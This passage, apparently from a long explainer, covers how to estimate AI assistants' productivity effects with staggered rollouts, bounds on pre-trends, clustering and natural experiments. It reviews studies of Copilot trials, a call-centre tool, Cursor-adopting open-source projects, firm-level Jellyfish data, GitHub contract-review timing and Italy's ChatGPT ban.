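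A flat history doesn't rule out a change that arrives together with the assistant, and it may be flat only because the data are too noisy to show a slope. Suppose a firm's monthly estimates have a margin of error of two tickets. A real drift of half a ticket a month could easily go unnoticed for a few months before the start, and after six months of use it would add three tickets to the apparent effect. Roth has also shown that studies that go ahead only because they passed the test are a selected group, and this selection can make their bias worse.

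Some recent work, surveyed in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023), therefore allows trends to differ and asks how far they could have diverged. Rambachan and Roth (2023) base the limit on the earlier months. If the gap between the groups never moved by more than δ from one month to the next before the start, they assume that afterwards it moved on its own by at most M × δ a month, where the analyst chooses M. Suppose the estimated gain in the third month of use is 3 tickets and δ is 0.5. With M = 1, the gap could have drifted by 1.5 tickets over three months, so the true effect lies between 1.5 and 4.5, before allowing for sampling error. With M = 2, the range reaches zero. The analyst can then report that the finding holds unless trends diverged at least twice as fast after the start as they ever had before. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022)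 also uses differences from earlier periods to limit the possible size of the effect, including for treatments that start in several periods.

A bound like this is more useful to a manager than a passed pre-trend test, whose p-value few people can judge. Someone who knows the firm can judge whether a divergence twice as fast as any on record is plausible.

### When the waiting group changes too

Groups waiting for access in a staggered rollout usually know that their turn is coming, and any change they make to their behaviour in advance distorts the comparison. If they put off tedious work until they get the assistant, the teams that already have it look better than they are. If they start using a public chatbot while they wait, the teams with the assistant look worse than they are. When treatment is dated from the announcement, a group that hears in July that it will get access in September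 stops serving as a control in July.

Spillovers, or effects on colleagues who don't have the assistant, can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose half of a team has the assistant and each of those developers merges 4 more pull requests a month. If their teammates pick up some of their methods and merge 1 more each, a comparison within the team gives 3 and understates the gain. If the teammates merge 1 fewer because they are reviewing the extra code, the comparison gives 5, but the team gains only 3 per user. The second case is realistic, since the load on each reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. Giving access to whole teams at once keeps most of these effects inside the treated group, if the teams don't review one another's code.

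Giving access by team has a cost, because teammates' results are not independent. They share a manager, a codebase and a deadline, so a bad month for one is often a bad month for all. Statisticians allow for this by clustering, which means calculating the uncertainty as though each team, and not each person, were a separate piece of evidence. If m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates, the variance rises by a factor of about

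1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With teams of 6.2 people and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 2, so 1,130 developers provide about as much information as 550 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will report an interval about 30% too narrow.

Clustering becomes unreliable with few teams. Hull left out any comparison that had fewer than ten effective clusters or in which one cluster supplied more than a quarter of the weight. A firm with six departments would have too few clusters to meet that standard. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) applies the jackknife to Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes.

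### Planning the rollout as an experiment

Most of these difficulties shrink if the firm plans the measurement before it hands out the first licence. The easiest improvement is to randomize the order in which teams go live. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every group starts without the treatment, and groups switch over in random order until all of them have it. Because every team eventually gets the assistant, executives may accept this design where they would refuse a permanent control group. Random order also removes the need to argue that the teams' trends would have been parallel.

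Randomizing the order in which teams get the assistant does not fix the old regression. If teams A and B were identical and had drawn lots for their start dates, the data from the three months would be the same and the regression would still return 0. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random start dates the standard estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of effects, but that average may not be the one a manager wants.

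The gap between the first and last start dates matters as much as the order. Borusyak and colleagues prove that, if everyone is eventually treated, the effect of using the assistant for longer than this gap cannot be estimated without further assumptions. Suppose five waves start two months apart, the first in January and the last in September. The data can then show the effect of up to eight months of use. From July, only the last wave is still waiting, so the estimates for the seventh and eighth months of use depend entirely on comparing the first wave with the last. Making those two waves larger than the others would make these estimates more precise.

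Early trials of GitHub Copilot show what happens when the gap is short. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that three companies ran on their own developers in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code. Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, and Accenture to 61% of 320 developers in July 2023. An unnamed large electronics manufacturer staggered its rollout. It invited 3,054 developers over September and October 2023, choosing at random which teams went first, and everyone had access within six weeks.

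Cui and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument, meaning something that shifts who adopts the tool and affects output in no other way. In effect they divided the difference in output between earlier and later groups by the difference in use. The estimated gains in weekly pull requests were:

| Company | Developers | Design | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Control group for about seven months | 27.4% | 12.9 |
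| Accenture | 320 | Control group for about five months | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Staggered over six weeks | 54.0% | 42.6 |

The manufacturer had almost ten times as many developers as Accenture, but its standard error was more than twice as large. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 138%, which is too wide to be of much use to a manager. This is partly because developers there averaged only 0.73 pull requests a week and had none in many weeks. The larger problem is that the analyst divides the difference in output by the difference in Copilot use. If early invitations make developers only 10 percentage points more likely to be using Copilot in a given week, the analyst divides by 0.1, which multiplies every random fluctuation in output by ten. Cui and colleagues weighted the experiments by precision to get their pooled gain of 26.1%, with a standard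 error of 10.3. The manufacturer received only about 6% of the weight, even though it had the most developers.

A long control period isn't enough either if people don't use the tool. Only 8.5% of the developers whom Microsoft invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5% within another two weeks, but the company ended the experiment early in April because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, so the useful contrast lasted only weeks. Cui and colleagues recovered some precision by giving more weight to periods when use differed most between the groups, which cut Microsoft's standard error from 24.8 to 12.9. This also moved the estimate from 10.5% to 27.4%, which shows that the choice of weights can change the answer when there is little data. If Copilot was improving at the time, the weighting also changes which version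 of it the estimate describes.

Ignoring the lottery and comparing developers before and after their own first use gives estimates that look far more precise. At the manufacturer, this approach gave a gain of 1.7% with a standard error of 2.5. At Accenture it gave 52.7%, about three times the experimental estimate. The approach assumes parallel trends among people who chose when to adopt, and it uses the two-way regression, which tends to understate gains that grow with use. With this method, Cui and colleagues found larger gains after three months of use than in the first three months, but the experimental data were too noisy to confirm this. The small standard error at the manufacturer reflects only random noise, so the estimate could be wrong by much more.

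The firm also needs to log use from the start, both for people with access and for those still waiting. Accenture ran an earlier Copilot experiment in April 2023, then laid off 42% of the developers taking part and abandoned it. Usage records for the control group began only in October, so Cui and colleagues had to assume no one in it had used Copilot before then. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and left the experiment out of their main results. Including it would have lowered the pooled gain from 26% to 21%.

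## What staggered rollouts in call centres and software firms found

Few firms assign access at random, so researchers have mostly studied rollouts whose order depended on training schedules, budgets and people's own choices. Four such studies cover customer support workers, developers at one company, open-source software projects and several hundred firms. The estimated gain shrinks as the outcome broadens from one worker's output to a firm's completed work.

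### A support tool that reached a few people at a time

The best-known of these rollouts began in the autumn of 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, at a large American seller of business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for the company. The company gave some of them an assistant that ran on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family. A supplier had trained the model further on past chats, labelled to show which had ended well and which came from the company's best performers. The assistant suggested replies during the chat and linked to internal documentation. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they adopted about 38% of them.

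Today's assistants can handle much more of such a conversation, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a call centre would see in late 2026, but the rollout is still instructive. Workers had to attend a three-hour online training session before they could use the tool, and only two of the supplier's employees ran the sessions, on top of other full-time duties. The company had also bought a limited number of licences. Managers chose who attended and tried to send teammates to different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. About 5% of the average team had access in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021. People doing the same job in the same office therefore got the tool months apart, largely because of when their training was scheduled.

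Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many customer problems each worker resolved per hour. Workers who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. A regression that controlled only for month and location put the gain at 23.9%, but more than a third of that came from differences between workers. When the economists compared workers with their own earlier records and controlled for the usual improvement with experience, the gain fell to 15.2%, or 0.3 extra problems an hour.

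The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes from 43, and workers also handled more chats at once. The share of problems resolved (82%) and customers' ratings barely changed. The resolution figures cover only part of the workforce because some subcontractors did not record quality consistently.

Managers might have sent their strongest workers for training first, or the ones who most needed help, so the economists checked the result in several ways. In August 2020 the company had run a pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool. The economists had no information on the control group, so they compared the 22 workers who got the tool with colleagues who did not yet have it, and found gains of similar size. They also used the date when a worker's team first got access as an instrument,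 since managers have less reason to time a whole team's start by one person's performance. This gave a gain of 0.55 problems an hour, nearly double the main estimate of 0.30. The checks support the finding that the tool helped, but the gap between the two estimates makes the size of the gain less certain than "15.2%" suggests. The newer estimators for staggered rollouts mostly gave larger gains than the old regression, as expected if the benefit grew after workers started using the tool.

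The gains went mainly to weaker and newer workers. Workers in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more problems an hour, while those in the highest fifth gained nothing. Workers with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, but those with more than a year did not improve. New workers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took workers without it eight to ten months to reach.

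Some of this pattern could arise without the tool, because workers who have just had a few unusually bad months tend to recover anyway. If that explained the result, the best workers' output should have dropped after the tool arrived, but in the raw records, output rose in both the top and bottom thirds of workers. Workers also kept some of their gains during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, so they had apparently learned from the tool.

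Among the best workers, the share of problems resolved and customers' ratings both fell slightly, and both declines were statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted these workers or tempted them to send a ready-made reply instead of writing a better one. The supplier kept training the tool on the best workers' chats, so if those workers stop writing their own replies, later versions will have less to learn from.

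### A company that asked for twice the output

In the call centre, a timetable largely determined when people got the tool. At the software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity, developers decided for themselves when to start. He and colleagues had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The raw rise was 2.09 times per active developer. It was 2.31 times on the company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests but includes months in which an engineer produced none. Their preferred estimate of what AI added is 1.46 times, and the answer depends a good deal on the method:

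| Method | Effect of starting to use AI (log points) | Pull requests multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One company-wide shift after the email | +0.354 | 1.42 |
| A separate adjustment for every calendar month | +0.201 | 1.22 |
| Group-by-group averaging | +0.162 (not significant) | 1.18 |
| Imputation | +0.132 (p < 0.10) | 1.14 |

A coefficient of b log points corresponds to e^b times as many pull requests. All four methods compare developers with their own earlier months. Adjusting for calendar month cuts the first estimate by about 40%, because much of the rise occurred among AI users and non-users in the same months. The last two methods also exclude developers who already use AI from the control group, and the estimate falls again.

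The preferred figure of 1.46 is higher than all four of these because it answers a slightly different question. The table treats AI as a single step up that stays the same ever after. He and colleagues also fitted a version in which the gain can grow:

log(pull requests) = developer + month + β₁ × (using AI) + β × log(1 + AI-written lines so far).

The step on starting is +0.11, and the accumulated lines add about +0.27 at the level of use in April 2026, for a total of +0.38, or 1.46 times. That is the gain at the end of the study, while the table gives averages over all the months since people started. If the gain grows with use, these averages will be lower than the gain at the end.

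He and colleagues give another reason why the newer estimators may underestimate the effect. By early 2026 almost everyone used AI, and the few people who didn't were also producing more. The newer estimators assume that without AI, everyone's output would have risen as much as the non-users' did. Suppose users' output rose by 90% and non-users' by 60%. The estimated effect is then 1.9/1.6, or about 1.19 times. That is correct if the 60% rise had nothing to do with AI and came from, say, pressure from the target. If some of it came from AI, the estimate leaves out part of the effect. This could easily have happened, because about a third of the 113 developers who never appeared in the usage logs had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. Counting those developers as users raised the baseline estimate from +0.354 to +0.410.

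The evidence for a growing effect is weaker than it first looks, though. He and colleagues found that the average gain levelled off after each developer's first month. The imputation estimate was 1.22 times after three months and 1.21 times after nine. The effect grows mainly when they measure time in lines of AI-written code instead of months. The heaviest quarter of users tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so part of the relationship is mechanical, as He and colleagues accept. They conclude that AI's effect on the whole company lies between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, depending on how much of the shared rise AI caused. With the newer estimators, the lower end would be nearer 1.15.

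The pattern of gains also differed from the call centre's. Estimates ranged from 27% for ordinary engineers to 42% for senior ones, with no significant difference between engineering grades, and managers gained most, at 86%. The support tool passed on what the best workers already wrote, so it was of little use to them. A coding assistant produces drafts that somebody has to judge, which may be why experienced developers benefited at least as much as junior ones. The age of the code mattered more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically significant.

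### Checking whether developers gamed the target

Developers could easily game the company's target by splitting one change into three. He et al. looked for signs of this in four places.

A developer padding their pull request count to please management could have started as soon as the email arrived, with or without AI. But the rise that coincided with the email was only about 10%, and most of the increase followed each developer's own use of AI. Splitting work into more pull requests would also have made them smaller, but the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the typical pull request grew. This is good evidence against splitting but weaker evidence of more work, because the number of files per pull request did not change and AI may write longer code. Once the analysis adjusts for calendar months, the increase in total lines changed when a developer starts using AI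 is small and not statistically significant.

The third check was the type of work. At April 2026 levels of use, developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, against 1.8 times overall. Routine maintenance grew at about the overall rate, so the extra pull requests were not mostly easy chores. However, He and colleagues sorted the work by titles and branch names, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. They could classify the titles of about 78% of AI-labelled pull requests, against 63% of the others, which may inflate the growth measured in each category.

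They also checked whether developers were just working longer. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, compared with 14.1, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Together, the four checks make it unlikely that the rise was only a result of how output was counted. The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

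### Review as the bottleneck

A second developer normally reads a pull request before it becomes part of the product, to catch mistakes and to learn how the code is changing. By April 2026 the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. As a result, the load on each reviewer doubled and automated reviewers took over much of the work.

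The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

AI-written changes also took longer to merge once review began. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-labelled ones spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge. Reviewers did not send them back more often, but left somewhat more comments and took more time. Before the volume grew, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a proper human review took more than 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still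 around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through proper human review.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. Counting fixes within a week or two will detect code that breaks quickly, but not code that works and is getting harder to change, which takes longer to show.

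### Fast starts and slower code in open-source projects

Some of the same researchers had already looked for that slower kind of damage in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each project's adoption from when a file of instructions for Cursor first appeared alongside its code. They compared the adopters with 1,380 projects that had no such file, chosen by propensity score matching. This method estimates from a project's recent history how likely it was to adopt Cursor, then pairs each adopter with non-adopters that had been about as likely to do so.

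Lines of code added to the projects rose three- to fivefold in the first month and commits rose by 55%, but both gains had faded after two months. Over the whole period, lines added were up by 29% and commits by a statistically insignificant 3%. Warnings from software that scans code for likely defects rose by 30%, and the code's complexity, a score for how hard it is to follow, rose by 42%. These two increases did not fade.

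A larger codebase will contain more warnings and more complexity even if each line is as good as before. For a given amount of code, Cursor had no effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. So most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from writing more code, and a smaller part from writing code that was harder to follow.

The quality result also depends on the estimator. The 30% and 42% figures come from imputation, while group-by-group averaging gives falls of 10% and 4%, neither statistically significant. The researchers point out that many groups of projects with the same start month had fewer than 100 members, which makes group-by-group averaging noisy, and that the two methods adjust differently for other changes in a project. They advise caution about the quality findings. The fading speed gain is better supported, since all the methods show the same pattern.

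The reason the speed gain faded is less clear. Messier code is slower to work on, and in the researchers' model rising complexity and warnings do appear to cut later output. But complexity would have had to more than triple, or warnings to rise at least fivefold, to cancel the whole gain. The researchers think it more likely that many volunteers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. The instruction file is evidence only that somebody once set the tool up. The speed gain persisted in months when a project was still editing the file, which fits this explanation. But people may also edit the file in months when they are busy with the project, which would produce the same pattern.

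A later study by an overlapping group, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, looked at projects that adopted coding agents. Agents raised the number of commits by 28–38% whether or not the team had given them written instructions. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, code complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them. Careful teams are more likely both to write instructions and to keep their code tidy, so the instructions themselves may explain little of this difference. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

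### From code written to work finished

A review queue slows everyone in a company, including people who never use AI. Comparing colleagues in the same month cannot detect a delay they all share, but comparing whole firms can. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that track their engineers' work with Jellyfish, an analytics platform. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a project-tracking program. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from its first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor.

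Firms that adopted later, or not at all, served as controls. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing was close to accidental, because legal approval, security checks and small pilots take much longer in some firms than in others. This is plausible for firms that began the process together, but less so for the decision to begin, since fast-growing or well-run firms may start sooner.

The estimates cover two generations of tools. Earlier tools, which suggest code as a developer works, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant. These are average effects across everyone in a firm that has the tool, so they should be lower than the effects on people who use it.

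Chen and Stratton then looked at completed issues and epics. An issue is a piece of work a team has written down, such as a fault to fix or a function to add, and it counts as resolved once the code is running in the product. An epic is a whole project or feature made up of many issues. Neither completed issues nor epics rose significantly. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output above 12%. If pull requests rose by 23%, at most about half of that gain reached finished work, and possibly none did. Economists call this incomplete pass-through.

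They trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the one company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took longer but didn't need more rounds of revision. The difference may come from that company's unusual commitment to AI or its heavy use of automated review.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, coding activity rose by as much as 180% with the full range of AI tools, the number of projects by about 50%, and releases by about 30%. These developers chose their own tools, so enthusiasm may inflate all three figures, but it does not obviously explain why they get smaller at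 each step.

Demirer and colleagues describe software as a chain with weak links, in which AI speeds up some steps and people still do the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, with 0 meaning not at all. In the standard formula, with equal weights for illustration,

output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3.

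Here A is the work AI does and H is the work people do. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and no increase in A can raise it by more than 26%. A firm in this position gains more from freeing up its reviewers than from buying a better code generator, at least until AI can review code well.

The four studies compare different units, count different things and have different people left as controls:

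| Study | What adopted, and when | Who is left as control | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support workers, as training places allowed | Workers still waiting or never trained | Problems resolved per hour | +15% |
| He and colleagues (company) | Developers, when they first used AI | Developers not using AI, very few by 2026 | Pull requests per month | +14% to +46% |
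| He and colleagues (Cursor) | Projects, when they first stored an instruction file | Similar projects without the file, many probably using other AI | Lines added; complexity | +29%, fading after two months; +42% |
| Chen and Stratton (agents) | Firms, when they adopted the tool | Firms adopting later or never | Pull requests; completed issues | +23%; no significant rise |

A support worker's output is already close to an outcome, because when the worker resolves a chat, the customer benefits without anyone having to check the work. In software, the work has to pass through other people before anyone can use it. Even in a call centre, the firm's result could differ from the worker's output. Customers bring a limited number of problems, so a faster team would mean shorter waits or fewer paid hours, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure.

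Completed issues are an imperfect measure too. Teams decide for themselves how much work goes into one issue, and AI may lead them to write bigger ones, in which case output could grow while the count stayed flat. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that issues had become longer. This test handles size reasonably well but would probably miss improvements in quality, such as more testing or clearer documentation for the same task. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells tools for measuring engineering teams, raised this possibility about an earlier version of the study. It also suggested that firms were still learning to use AI, or were giving it mainly low-risk work.

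The evidence on quality gives little sign of a hidden improvement. In the 718 firms, more changes needed revision. In the open-source projects, complexity and warnings either rose or did not clearly change, and the company with the target saw no clear change in reversed code. Better software should also attract more users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four major app stores but no increase in total use, although new apps differ from improvements to an established firm's product. The margin of error is a better reason for doubt, because Chen and Stratton's estimates do not rule out a 10% increase in completed issues, which would be valuable to most firms.

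## Bans, contract dates and eligibility rules as natural experiments

Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms works only if when a firm adopts AI has little to do with how fast it was already growing. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, checked this for GitHub Copilot. They linked GitHub's records for 5,414 large firms to monthly employment figures built mainly from LinkedIn profiles, covering January 2021 to June 2025. In September 2022, before GitHub sold Copilot to companies, the firms that later bought it averaged 10,754 employees and had grown by 10.5% over the previous year, compared with 4,218 employees and 5.4% growth for the other firms.

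Ignoring differences in firms' earlier hiring can produce contradictory answers. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to non-buyers, buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by about 10%, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. An analyst could use the first number to argue that AI destroys jobs and the second to argue that it creates them. Both probably come from the hiring boom of 2021, which was larger at the firms that later bought Copilot. Their later hiring looks low compared with the boom, and the people hired during it keep their headcount high.

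A natural experiment avoids this problem if an outside event, date or rule can serve as an instrument, as the random invitations did in Cui and colleagues' Copilot trials. Researchers can use data to check whether the instrument shifted adoption. They must also assume that it affected the outcome only through adoption, which economists call the exclusion assumption. This assumption always rests partly on argument, because nobody can list everything else an event might have changed.

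### Contract reviews scheduled before the product existed

Every firm in Raymond and Dillon's study already paid GitHub to store and manage its code, and met GitHub's sales staff about once a year to review the contract. In a large firm, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before developers can install it, and the contract review already brings them together. Even before Copilot, the share of firms adding GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

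GitHub began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from the schedule as it stood in December 2022, so no firm could have picked its date with Copilot in mind. They compared firms that had reached their review with firms that had not yet reached theirs, using the imputation method of Borusyak and colleagues.

About 4% of firms without Copilot bought it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Six months after their review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and after twelve months the gap was 19.3 points. In the twelfth month, the firms past their review also hired 7.6% fewer technical staff, meaning people who build, test, secure or support software. For the average firm, that is about 1.35 fewer hires out of 17.7 a month. The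 number of people leaving did not change measurably.

The 7.6% fall in hiring is the effect of reaching a review. It is smaller than the effect of Copilot because the review didn't change whether most firms had Copilot. Some would have bought it by then anyway, and others still hadn't. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall came from the roughly one in five firms that adopted it because of a review. The effect on those firms is then the change in hiring divided by the change in adoption, as in the Copilot trials.

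Raymond and Dillon's headline estimate, a 29% fall in hiring, comes from this division. It uses quarterly data, though, so it isn't the 7.6% scaled up:

| | Month 12 after the review | Quarter 4 after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Change in technical hiring (log points) | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| Change in the share of firms with Copilot | +0.193 | +0.215 |
| First row divided by second | −0.41 | −0.34 |
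| Implied fall in hiring at firms the review led to adopt | 34% | 29% |

The division magnifies the uncertainty as well as the effect. The 95% interval around the 29% runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The monthly figure of 7.6% is statistically significant, but the quarterly figure used to calculate the 29% is not. The evidence that reviews lowered hiring is therefore fairly good, but the size of Copilot's effect is very uncertain.

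The 29% estimate applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because their review came round, not to enthusiasts that bought it as soon as they could. This affects how much of the wider slump in technical hiring can be attributed to AI. Technical hiring across the sample coincidentally also fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot explains 19% of that fall if it lowered hiring only at the firms that the reviews led to adopt, and 51% if every firm that bought it reacted in the same way. The enthusiasts may have reacted less, for example because they used the tool to take on more projects, but contract dates can't be used to find out whether they did.

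### Could the reviews have changed hiring in some other way?

The most obvious way the exclusion assumption could fail is through budget timing. If firms set their budgets at about the time they review contracts, hiring might fall after a review even if no one discusses Copilot. Raymond and Dillon tested this with a placebo, which means repeating the analysis for a period when the assistant could have had no effect. They moved each review date back a year, to before companies could buy Copilot, and found no significant change in hiring.

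That test is less reassuring than it sounds because it follows firms for only two quarters after the false review, and the real decline didn't become clear until the third and fourth. Two quarters after the false reviews, hiring was down by 0.033 log points, compared with 0.050 after the real ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the two are hard to distinguish statistically.

Two other checks are more persuasive. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews, though it should have if firms had frozen recruitment generally. Within technical work, the fall was concentrated among junior staff in the roles that involve the most coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40% or so, with no clear change for experienced engineers or for people who run systems and infrastructure. A firm trimming its budget might well cut junior jobs first, but it would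 have little reason to spare those that involve less coding.

The review dates were not quite random either. GitHub's sales teams had originally signed their biggest customers early in the year, so firms with early reviews tended to be larger. Allowing large and small firms to follow different trends changed the estimates for technical hiring and departures by at most 0.008 log points.

The calculation also assumes that hiring depends on whether a firm has Copilot, not on how long it has had it. If the effect grows with use, the review also lowers hiring at firms that would have bought Copilot a few months later anyway. Those firms add to the fall in hiring but not to the count of extra adopters, so dividing one by the other would exaggerate the effect.

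Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which supplied the licence and contract records. A finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to promote the product, although it supports the idea that Copilot saves labour. But managers may have hired fewer people because they expected gains that never came, and Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from actual labour savings. For a firm that wants to know whether an assistant improved its work, the method is more useful than the result. Software suppliers routinely sell new products at scheduled reviews, so researchers can use contract dates again to study later models.

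### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

A ban is cleaner in one respect, since everyone loses access on the same day and no user chooses when. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to them. The authority's reasons were unrelated to how much software Italians were writing, so the ban is a good candidate for a natural experiment. Two research groups used it to study developers' public activity on GitHub and reached different conclusions.

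Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared Italian developers with developers in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They measured whether each developer did any productive work, such as submitting code, on a given day. The ban had no detectable effect overall. Among less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of such work rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers' output did not change, though they closed slightly fewer issues. One reading is that ChatGPT had been slowing novices down with faulty code whose faults they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that ChatGPT might also have distracted them.

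Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for much longer and found that output was 6.4% lower during the ban, with the largest drops among less experienced developers.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, four weeks after |
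| Measure of output | Whether a developer did productive work that day | New projects, commits and pull requests |
| Effect of the ban overall | No detectable change | 6.4% lower |
| Effect on less experienced developers | Higher output | The largest fall |

Random noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The margin of error in the four-day study rules out a fall of more than about 4% in the chance that a developer worked on a given day. But a developer can work every day and still produce less, so both overall results could be right.

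Study length also matters. In the four-day study, the effect on novices peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, which looks more like a brief reaction than a lasting change. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days cannot capture software work's cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. A four-week period is a better guide to the effect of losing the tool, but it also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the results. Kreitmeir and Raschky were at least able to check their short period by repeating the comparison with a false ban a few days earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. They found no effect in either case.

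Only Italy had the ban, so adding more developers to the sample cannot rule out a national event, such as a conference or a deadline, that affected many Italians at once.

Many people also evaded the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. GitHub Copilot remained available throughout. The studies therefore estimate the effect of the ban, which is smaller than the effect of ChatGPT on the people who depended on it.

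Dividing the average fall by the change in use, as in the contract study, estimates the fall among developers who lost ChatGPT. GitHub's public records don't show who was using it, but suppose a quarter of Italian developers were and the ban stopped all of them. The 6.4% average fall would then mean a fall of about 26% for each of those users. If half of them used a workaround, the fall for each of the others would be about 51%, which seems far too large for a chatbot that was less than five months old. Either ChatGPT use was already very widespread by April 2023, or the 6.4% includes something besides the loss of ChatGPT.

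Removing a tool also doesn't simply undo the effects of introducing it. People who have arranged their work around an assistant may be slower without it than they were before it existed, so estimates from a short ban could overstate its benefit. People may also keep what the assistant taught them, as the call-centre workers did during software outages, which would make the estimates too low. Over four weeks, either effect could be larger.

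If losing access to ChatGPT caused the declines in April, they should have reversed in May, after the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% when access ended and that their reviews and discussions rose by 9.6% when it returned. Opposite movements in each measure at the two dates would be much stronger evidence than a change at only one.

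### Free Copilot for leading open-source developers

Eligibility rules can also serve as an instrument. When GitHub began selling Copilot to the general public in June 2022, most people had to pay $10 a month, but developers who maintained open-source projects ranked above a cutoff got it free. GitHub ranked the projects by a secret formula. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) uses regression discontinuity to compare developers just above and just below the cutoff.

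The reasoning is that a developer whose project barely qualified is much like one whose project barely missed, so a sudden difference between them at the line is probably due to the free access. The researchers fitted

activity = β₀ + β₁ × eligible + β₂ × rank + β₃ × (eligible × rank) + ε,

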